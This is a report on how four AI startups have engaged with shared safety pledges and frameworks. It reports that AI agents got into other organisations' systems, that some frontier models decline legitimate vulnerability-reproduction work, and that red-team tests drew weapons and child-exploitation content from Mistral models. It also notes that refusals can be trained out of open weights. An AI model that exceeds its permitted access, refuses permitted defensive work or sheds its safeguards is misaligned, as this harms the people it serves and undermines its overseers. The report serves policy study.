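# How Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Mistral have engaged with shared AI safety pledges

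## The four startups and the pledges they could have joined

Shared AI safety pledges are public commitments that several AI developers make in common. The practice took hold in 2023, when American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House and governments met developers at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Two later pledges matter most for this report. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), in which companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks from their most capable models. In July 2025, the European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Both are voluntary, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both.

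Younger companies have a patchier record. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs", independent research companies founded within two years by people from the big laboratories. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI are neolabs. Mistral AI is slightly older and sells models to businesses and governments.

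### The companies

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, formerly of Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Its stated purpose is to put frontier AI into everyone's hands. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 with open weights, so anyone may download the trained parameters and the company cannot recall them. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML.

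Safe Superintelligence launched on 19 June 2024, four weeks after the Seoul summit. Its founders were Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, his OpenAI colleague Daniel Levy, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human intellectual ability across a broad range of tasks. The company raised $1 billion within four months and was later reportedly valued at $32 billion. It still had no product when Nvidia took a stake in July 2026, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Reports of the total investment differ. Singh, citing The Economist, gives $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, while Globes gives $7 billion in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*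 (2026). Globes also reported in late August 2026 that a first model might be close.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. It aims, in Singh's paraphrase, to build AI that extends human will and judgement. In July 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion from investors including Nvidia, AMD and Cisco. In September 2026 it was discussing a valuation of $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. The company sells Tinker, a service for customising models, and the first model it built itself was Inkling. In November 2026 it released a successor, Inkling 2 Small, only on Tinker. It planned to release the weights a week later, after outside testers had finished with the model, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with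 594 billion parameters*.

Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in March 2024 and ran it without public announcements for about a year. The company began by developing coding agents. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation and presented itself as an American lab for open frontier models, with the aim of making the most capable AI available to everyone. It had not yet released a model of its own.

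### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments on the day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Mistral was one of the few small companies among the sixteen.

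AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy from an archive of AI laws and policies, has a preamble, eight numbered points under three "outcomes", and a closing note of definitions. In the preamble, the companies commit to publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also affirm existing good practices, including external red-teaming (testing by outside organisations that try to draw harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities from a model), protecting unreleased model weights, and publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do.

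Outcome 1, which covers risk, takes up five of the eight points. Signatories agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training, considering results from independent evaluators and governments where that makes sense. They also agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one. They will describe the mitigations meant to keep risk below the thresholds and what they will do if those fail. In point IV, the strongest promise in the document, they commit not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. Under point V, they agree to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

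Outcome 2 covers accountability, which here means internal governance with named roles, assigned responsibilities and enough resources. Outcome 3 is transparency. Companies report publicly on how they are implementing the other points, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial information to an extent that the benefit to society doesn't justify. They also explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in checking them.

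The company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its mitigations are good enough. Governments may have input on the thresholds "as appropriate".

The closing note limits the pledge to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This standard rises every time somebody releases a better model, so a startup a year behind the leaders could sign and then argue, with some justification, that none of its models is covered yet. But the definition does not clearly excuse the startup from producing a framework, because the preamble sets a due date that applies however capable its models are. This leaves a young company with a modest model some room to argue about what the pledge requires of it.

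The Seoul commitments provide for no inspector, no penalty and no procedure for removing a company that does nothing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the government's announcement and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) recalled a Politico report that three of the four developers who had earlier agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release had yet to give it access. Asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the British ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". In practice the pressure comes from outsiders who track compliance, above all METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and publishes a running list of the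 companies that have produced a framework.

The list of signatories grew after May 2024. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI on 7 February 2025, the last working day before the Paris summit. Magic is a small Californian company that openly aims to build artificial general intelligence, so a company could join without being large or having a famous product. The four joined under a different governing party from the one that had hosted the negotiations, so the commitments continued after a change of government. How these companies came to join is unknown. The ministry did not answer MLex's questions, and the text of the commitments has no application procedure. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 7 February 2025 as its latest update, and in December 2025 METR still counted sixteen original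 signatories and four later ones.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a published document in which a company sets out which severe risks it tests for, at what level it acts, and what it then does. The company usually starts with a threat model, a plausible way a model's abilities could lead to catastrophe, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. From this it derives a capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them. A company then tests its models against the threshold and ties each result to a safeguard. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.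 The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the large developers' industry body, likewise recommends describing the mitigations planned at each threshold.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and found nine recurring elements, though not every framework contains all nine.

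| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the trained parameters against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and safeguards in the model against misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it would stop a release | 9 |
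| Conditions for halting development | When it would stop building | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not understate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of the framework | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the document | 12 |

The elements shared by all the frameworks demand the least of a company. Those that could delay a product are less common, although point IV of the Seoul commitments is a promise to stop in extreme cases. METR found conditions for halting deployment or development in every framework except Cohere's. Magic and Nvidia had them only for development, and Naver, Amazon and xAI only for deployment. Some of this variety is legitimate, since the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk or deployment context as well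 as by capability. Still, publishing a framework is a low bar, because a company can do it without including the central promise to stop in extreme cases.

For a startup the bar was lower still, because METR had written most of the document in advance. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. It cites work from December 2024, so METR cannot have finished it much before the Paris deadline. The template has two tiers. "Pre-Frontier Measures" apply at once and consist mainly of running cheap public benchmarks. A developer may treat its model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if three conditions hold:

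- the model scores below a general capability threshold, set for example at the frontier of early 2024;
- it scores well below experts and leading models on tests related to dangerous abilities;
- the developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the pass marks blank and lists reference scores beside them. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79 per cent, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 per cent and GPT-4o 57.4 per cent. A company would choose a pass mark comfortably below these scores, publish its own scores with each release and consult an outside auditor every three to six months.

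Once any condition fails, the "Frontier Measures" apply. The developer thoroughly tests whether its models can help with chemical and biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. It repeats the tests at least every six months and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. It halts development or deployment until the required safeguards are in place. METR warns that these measures may be inadequate for the most advanced developers and suggests that companies make them more detailed.

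Most developers already run the general benchmarks, so a small team could write a first framework of this kind in days or weeks, most of it spent deciding who is responsible for what. The template's example thresholds date from early 2024, and a competitive 2026 model would exceed them immediately. A company that adopted them today would therefore face the more demanding requirements with its first serious release. This weakens the case for Thinking Machines adopting the template more than it does for Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing and could have adopted it in early 2025 with almost no effort.

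METR also drafted a fuller model document for frontier developers, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. It drew on the third draft of the EU's code and was available in English, French and Chinese, free of copyright. The August 2025 version follows the final code. In *Published company policies*, METR describes both examples as illustrations only, not recommendations, and offers to talk to any frontier laboratory considering a framework.

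### The Code of Practice

The European code, unlike the Seoul commitments, has a law behind it. Independent experts drafted the code, which was published on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The first supplies a standard form for documenting the model, and the second offers ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes from the amount of computation used in training. Only this chapter resembles the Seoul commitments. Its signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including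 at least one that the model has not yet reached.

To sign the code, a person with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, completes a form and emails it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules. Under guidance from the European Commission (2025), any provider "or potential future provider" can sign, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. There is no deadline, though the Commission asked companies already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025. A company can also leave out a chapter, but it must then prove compliance with that part of the law by other means. xAI, for example, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A developer with no systemic-risk model can opt into that chapter, naming the models to which it will apply the measures.

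In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether a signatory keeps to the code, which is simpler for the company than building a compliance case from scratch. The Commission is also lenient early on, treating signatories that have not implemented everything right away as acting in good faith. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but it must report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to show how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

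By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Mistral and not counting xAI. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection were not listed, although the Commission cautions that new signatures can take time to appear.

### Joining, publishing, honouring and branding

In this report, a company joins a shared pledge or safety body when it is publicly listed as a party or member. Nvidia, for example, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, when its name was added to the list.

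Publishing means releasing a safety framework, which a company can do without joining a pledge. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before companies could sign the Seoul commitment.

A company honours a pledge if it does what the pledge asks by the stated date, so far as outsiders can check. Anthropic honoured the promise to publish a safety framework by releasing version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, four months before the Paris deadline. The promise to abandon a dangerous model is harder to check, because outsiders would rarely learn that such a model existed. A company can also join a pledge without honouring it. Mistral joined on the first day, but in 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the signatories without a framework.

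Safety branding means presenting safety as a company's purpose or distinguishing feature in its name, mission, recruiting or fundraising. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example in the industry. Its website describes building safe superintelligence as "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap", and the company uses the same page to recruit.

### What each company could have joined

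A company may not have signed a pledge because nobody asked it to, because it did not yet exist or had nothing the pledge would cover, or because it considered the pledge and declined. Only the last reason reveals much about the company's attitude to shared pledges, and it is also the hardest to establish from outside.

| Company | Founded | Seoul list, 21 May 2024 | Additions of 7 February 2025 | Code of Practice, from 10 July 2025 |
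|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | April 2023 | Signed | Already on the list | Signed |
| Reflection | March 2024 | Two months old, in stealth | Still in stealth | Eligible, not listed |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Did not exist | Eligible, not added | Eligible, not listed |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Did not exist | Founded that month | Eligible, not listed |

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines could not yet join at Seoul, and the same is nearly true of Reflection, which governments had little chance of noticing. Of the three, only Safe Superintelligence was in a different position when companies were added in February. By then it had been public for more than seven months, had raised its first billion dollars, and had a far higher profile than Magic, so it could probably have joined had it wanted to. It is not publicly known whether the company or the British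 government approached the other, so we can say that it did not join but not that it declined. Thinking Machines started just as the list changed for what seems to have been the last time. Nobody has tested whether a company that asked to join in, say, 2026 would be accepted.

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection have been free to sign the Code of Practice since July 2025, because it requires no invitation and is open to future providers. Their absence still does not amount to a refusal. Meta's head of global affairs announced publicly that month that the company would not sign, and gave reasons, but no comparable statement from the three startups is known. They may also have less reason to sign, since signing mainly makes dealings with the AI Office easier, which matters little to a company with no model on the European market. Little can therefore be inferred from Safe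 Superintelligence's absence, and more from that of Thinking Machines, which has released models.

A company could write a safety framework without an invitation or a regulator, and METR's drafts were free to copy. Yet all twelve companies that METR counted in December 2025 as having published a framework had signed the Seoul commitments. METR counted no framework from Mistral, which had also signed, or from Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, which had not.

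## Mistral's signatures and what it published afterwards

Of the four companies, only Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the Code of Practice. It missed the Paris deadline for a safety framework, and ten months later METR still listed it among six signatories without one.

No later framework from Mistral is known, though the evidence after December 2025 is thin. In June 2026, METR's comparison of published frameworks still covered the same twelve companies and did not include Mistral. But it also cited an outdated version of Anthropic's policy, so METR had probably not revised the page for some time. The last outside list confirming that Mistral had no framework therefore dates from December 2025.

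### A framework the public cannot see

Mistral may have written a framework without publishing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* summarizes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as covering safety frameworks and incident reporting. The main reader of such a framework is the AI Office, and under METR's example framework the developer publishes summaries only as necessary. Mistral could therefore satisfy the Code by sending its framework to the AI Office, but at Seoul it promised to publish one.

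The chapter matters to Mistral only if one of its models passes the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations. Mistral has made this hard to check. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found that the company had disclosed no training compute figure and no hardware details for Mistral Medium 3, a model from 2025. The report also gave Mistral zero on all twenty indicators for training data, which the company says it does not discuss.

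The training compute of Mistral Large 4, the company's largest model, is easier to estimate. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, each of which Nvidia rates at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At a third of that speed, the chips would together pass 10²⁵ operations in a little over five weeks. Training runs for flagship models usually last longer, so Large 4 probably falls under the safety chapter, although this estimate is rough. If it does, Mistral should have a framework on file with the AI Office.

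### The other signatories that missed the date

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework and six had not. METR placed the other two, IBM and Samsung, in between, because each had published something that fell short of a framework for severe risks. The table compares the eight companies without a full framework to Cohere and Magic, two smaller companies that published one.

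| Signatory | Country | Joined | Published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | May 2024 | No framework |
| Zhipu | China | May 2024 | No framework |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | No framework |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | No framework |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | No framework |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | No framework |
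| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | Framework for AI that runs on devices |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Framework |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | Framework |

MiniMax and 01.AI had an excuse for missing the Paris date because they joined only three days before the summit. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had almost nine months to meet it. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, before it signed, and had stopped competing to build the leading models. Zhipu is the most similar to Mistral because it also went on to release strong open-weight models. Mistral compares Large 4 with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, among other rival models.

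Size does not explain the delay. Magic, which is much smaller than Mistral, published its AGI Readiness Policy in 2024, before it joined the commitments. Cohere is a better comparison, since it is also a young company that sells language models to businesses, and it published its framework in February 2025. Cohere's framework sets no conditions for halting development or deployment, so Mistral could have met the deadline with something equally undemanding. IBM, which has far more staff than Mistral or Cohere, did not produce a framework. Nvidia did, but only after an earlier version of METR's list had included it among the companies without one.

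A lack of money is an even weaker explanation now. In September 2026 Mistral raised $3.3 billion at a $24 billion valuation, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

Location fits the pattern somewhat better. All three Chinese signatories are among the six that did not publish a framework, whereas most of the American ones did. But of the two signatories from the United Arab Emirates, G42 published one and the Technology Innovation Institute did not, and Mistral is the only signatory from the European Union, so it cannot be compared with others there. A more likely explanation is that Mistral's leadership never agreed with the idea behind the frameworks.

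### Safety information before Large 4

Critics found that Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Meta refused to do. "It was not a mistake," chief executive Arthur Mensch told a conference held by Sifted, a European business publication. He argued that a model able to answer any prompt was the best route to safety. He compared models to a programming language, which people can use to write malware as well as ordinary software.

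Mistral's disclosures did not obviously change after it signed at Seoul. It released Large 24.11 in November 2024, six months after it affirmed the practice of publicly reporting what its models can and cannot do. Microsoft offers the model to customers through a catalogue, and its entry, *Mistral Large 24.11*, marks safety techniques, safety evaluations and known limitations as information the provider has not supplied. The entry is not Mistral's own documentation, so Mistral may have tested more than it passed on. Mistral's model card for Large 3, released in December 2025, lists known issues, but they concern performance. One is that dedicated reasoning models can do better on strict reasoning tasks.

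Outside tests of the models gave mixed results. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, gave Large 24.11 an overall grade of "Very Good" on its French-language safety benchmark, the second-best of five grades. The hazards tested ranged from defamation and hate to child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction. However, MLCommons graded the model together with a filter that screens its answers, as the title *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* indicates, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any filter.

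Enkrypt AI reported harsher results in 2025, after testing two Mistral models that process images as well as text, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral 12B. Enkrypt sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. It found Pixtral-Large 60 times more prone to producing child sexual exploitation material than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Euronews, 2025). It also found the Mistral models 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Multiples like these depend heavily on how rarely the comparison models fail. Even so, three months after Mistral's safety framework was due, the tests showed a large gap on risks that such frameworks are supposed to cover.

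### The child-safety pledge

The finding about child exploitation was especially awkward because Mistral had joined a separate shared pledge on the subject in 2024. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, led that effort with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology. Mistral's *Child abuse prevention* sets out what the company agreed to do.

The pledge is more concrete than the Seoul commitments and covers models from training to use. Mistral promises to keep abuse material out of its training data and to report any it confirms to the authorities. It also promises to stress-test its models for the ability to produce such material, to assess both new models before hosting them and those it already hosts, and to release models in phases while monitoring for abuse. Outsiders can easily check two of its promises, which are to include a child-safety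 section in every model card and to publish progress reports. The page has an unfilled template placeholder where it should direct readers to a Thorn document.

When Euronews asked Thorn about the Enkrypt results, a spokesperson said Thorn was not working with Mistral on any red-teaming, although the two were in discussions. The pledge does not require Mistral to test with Thorn, so this is not a breach, but it meant that Thorn, the organisation behind the pledge, could not vouch for Mistral's testing.

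Mistral was not among the twenty companies that first signed the Munich accord of February 2024, in which technology firms promised to act against deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral has said more about safety for Large 4, its most capable model, than for any other. On 6 October 2026 the company opened a public preview and said the weights would follow by the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported their release on 29 October.

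Between the two dates, according to Mistral, "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" were red-teaming a version of the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. Giving testers a less restricted version is sensible for an open-weight model, because it shows them roughly what an attacker could get after removing the safeguards. This testing is the kind of external red-teaming that Mistral affirmed at Seoul.

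The timetable weakened the testing. Mistral announced a release date for the weights while the testers were still working, so it had not publicly made the release depend on what they found. During the testing, Mistral also put the model through three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 28 to 41 per cent. Unless Mistral gave the testers updated copies along the way, they spent part of their time on a weaker model than the one the public received.

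The outside results Mistral has highlighted concern how useful the model is to defenders. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, ran Large 4 on its own benchmark for finding flaws in source code and reported that the model found as large a share of them as other leading models did. This is evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show whether the model would help an attacker or what the state authorities concluded.

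Mistral did publish a good deal about what the model can do in cybersecurity:

- On a test in which a model must reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it, the preview scored 82 per cent, which Mistral gives as the highest score of any model.
- The preview solved 93 per cent of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a set of challenges drawn from security competitions.
- The final model scored 51 per cent on the Cyber Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, which combines finding, reproducing and patching vulnerabilities.

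Mistral presents these scores mainly as reasons to use the model. It has published no score at which it would have withheld the weights, and point IV of the Seoul commitments has little practical meaning for a company that has not set such a threshold.

Mistral's main safety figure is that the final model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, up from 95 per cent for the preview. Mistral measured this on the cyber-related prompts of three public benchmarks, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. By the same measure, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 refused 94 per cent, GLM-5.3 87 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51 per cent. The 96.6 per cent covers only cyber prompts, though *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reported it as a rate for harmful requests in general. The figure doesn't show whether the model refuses to help with biological or chemical weapons, the subject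 on which Enkrypt had found the Pixtral models weak.

The refusal rate is also a poor guide to how a model with public weights will behave, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model on a modest set of examples until it stops refusing. The same news report noted Mistral's warning that the safeguards on its own service do not carry over automatically when customers run the model on their own machines, so those customers need to build their own. Mistral can adjust the protections on its service in response to live monitoring, but it cannot do this for copies that people have downloaded.

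Mistral has a serious argument for releasing the model anyway. Defending software often begins with proving that a flaw is real, which cautious models refuse to do. Mistral points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, score near zero on the reproduce-and-patch test because they decline the task. A company under attack also needs to keep access to its tools, and nobody can switch off a model with open weights.

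The release may also have added less danger than one would expect from Large 4's scores. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored higher on the same Cyber Index, at 57 and 56 per cent, so attackers already had better open models to choose from. This is a reasonable argument for release, but it depends on what rivals have already published and would not hold for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of capability. A framework would have been the natural place for Mistral to make this argument and say when it would stop applying.

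### Mensch on extreme risks

Mensch attended the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, but he has never accepted the fears that gave rise to it. He has called technology executives' preoccupation with AI outsmarting humans a "very religious" fascination (Hogg, 2025). In April 2024, a few weeks before Mistral signed at Seoul, Fortune (2024) reported his view that it was not safe to trust American competitors to set the ground rules for AI. That could be a reason to sign, since the Seoul text gave a French company a place in rules otherwise dominated by American companies, but it is a poor reason to follow up with a document modelled on those that Anthropic and OpenAI had written.

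Mensch's language has become sharper since. After an AI summit in India in February 2026, he said warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics", according to the press report *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, which survives as a forum repost. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged laboratories to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Mensch answered "Don't pace", TecnoAndroid reported in *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei*. TecnoAndroid attributed the reply to Mistral's position in the race, arguing that a leading company is in a position to call for a collective slowdown, while one that is catching up would be giving up its chance to compete.

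At the end of that month, Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He was speaking a day after OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for failing its safety standards, and in a year when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' systems (Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). He did not dismiss those incidents, saying that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects. Companies therefore need systems to contain them, he said, and Mistral supplies its customers with monitoring for that purpose.

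Mensch has fairly consistently held that the danger arises when a model is used, and that its users should manage it. In May 2026 he applied this to military customers, who bring in 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). The Seoul commitments rest on the opposite view, because they require the developer to decide before release whether a model is too dangerous to deploy. A chief executive with Mensch's view would see little point in writing down thresholds, and this probably explains the missing framework better than a lack of staff or money does.

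The comparison with a programming language is the weak point in this position, because a programming language gives an attacker no expertise, whereas a model that can find a flaw and reproduce it does much of the skilled work. Mensch has come close to conceding this. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate attacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest exploits. He added that Mistral's own models could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. He wanted to keep the French army from depending on an American supplier, but if he is right about Mistral's models, the company can no longer easily argue that they fall short of the "frontier AI" covered by the Seoul commitments. He also told CNBC that the American lead was "not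 extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation of models would narrow it considerably.

### Lobbying on the AI Act

Mensch took the same position on European law. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text of the AI Act, he argued publicly that it should remain a product safety law that regulated applications, not the general-purpose models underneath them. The governments of France, Germany and Italy also resisted binding rules for such models, but the Act included them. When Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral in February 2024, some members of the European Parliament complained that lobbying on behalf of a "European champion" had in effect helped an American giant.

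In early July 2025, Mistral signed an open letter organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative, in which the heads of several dozen European companies asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules put European firms at a disadvantage, and they wanted the pause to cover the duties for general-purpose models that were due to begin that August. In a policy playbook for Europe, Mistral likewise calls for "simplifying regulation without sacrificing values" and draws on its own experience of bureaucracy as a startup.

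Mistral signed the Code of Practice that same summer, which was consistent with asking for the pause. The Commission did not grant the pause, so the duties would apply whether or not Mistral signed, and signing was the easiest way for a company based in Paris to show that it met them. The signature is therefore weak evidence that Mistral supports the rules, but it may have more effect than the one at Seoul because the AI Office can ask to see the framework.

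## What Safe Superintelligence has and has not committed to in public

Safe Superintelligence has signed neither of the two shared pledges that Mistral signed. Its public position on safety consists of a one-page founding statement and remarks by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and current chief executive.

### The founding statement

Safe Superintelligence published the statement at its launch in June 2024 and still had it on its website in August 2025. Most of it describes the company and its goal. The founders call safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time" and present their company as the first "straight-shot" lab, meaning one that pursues that goal directly. They say their team, investors and business model are all aligned with it. They treat safety and capabilities together, as technical problems to solve through engineering and scientific breakthroughs.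 The rest is mainly a recruiting pitch for offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

Only one sentence comes close to a promise, the company's plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ...". Read literally, this would require the company to pause work on capabilities whenever safety falls behind, even if no catastrophe seems likely. That is more demanding than the Seoul commitments, under which a company stops only if it cannot keep a severe risk below a threshold. But the founders do not explain how they measure safety or capabilities, who decides which is ahead, or whether they would tell anyone if safety fell behind, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it is keeping to the plan.

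The founders also write that their business model insulates safety, security and progress from "short-term commercial pressures", but they never say what that business model is. When the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever in November 2025 how the company would make money, he replied that it was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". So the insulation comes from investors who are willing to pay for years of research. This does protect the company, which has no customers asking for features and no launch dates to meet, but how long the protection lasts depends on the investors, whose terms are private.

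Outsiders can check whether the company has stuck to a single product, and so far it has, since it sells nothing.

### What Sutskever has said since

Sutskever gave his fullest account of the company's plans in his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. When Patel asked whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He saw merit in staying out of the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time (he guessed 5 to 20 years for a system that learns as well as a human) and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

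Sutskever said he had changed his mind over the previous year and now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". He argued that people, including most who work on AI, cannot picture much stronger systems from a description. He said this might affect the company's plans. In his view, even a straight shot to superintelligence would involve a gradual release, and the only question was what to release first. Patel also argued for gradual release, saying that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them.

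The system Sutskever described would be awkward to test. He compared superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job after starting it. If a model keeps learning after release, the test results a safety framework relies on go out of date, and the developer has to keep testing while people use it. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes in August 2026 that constant learning could change a model's nature in unexpected ways. He was commenting on rumours about the company's first model, but the same concern applies to the system Sutskever described.

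Sutskever also predicted that fierce competitors would begin to collaborate on safety as AI became more powerful, and he cited a first small step by OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once their systems felt powerful, and that governments and the public would want something done. He thought the companies would eventually settle on roughly the same strategy. They would find a way to talk to each other and make sure that the first real superintelligence cared for people or for sentient life in general. He also said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, perhaps through some kind of agreement, but he did not know how to do it. He was speaking about the industry and did not say that his own company would join or propose such an agreement.

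Within a year, events had moved some way in the direction Sutskever predicted. In July 2026, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Sutskever added a comment that closely resembles what he told Patel, writing that dealing with AI's future power "will require unprecedented measures, such as the ones described here". He also warned that the measures would work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse. This is probably his clearest public support for collective restraint, but he was endorsing a request to a government as an individual, which does not commit Safe Superintelligence to anything.

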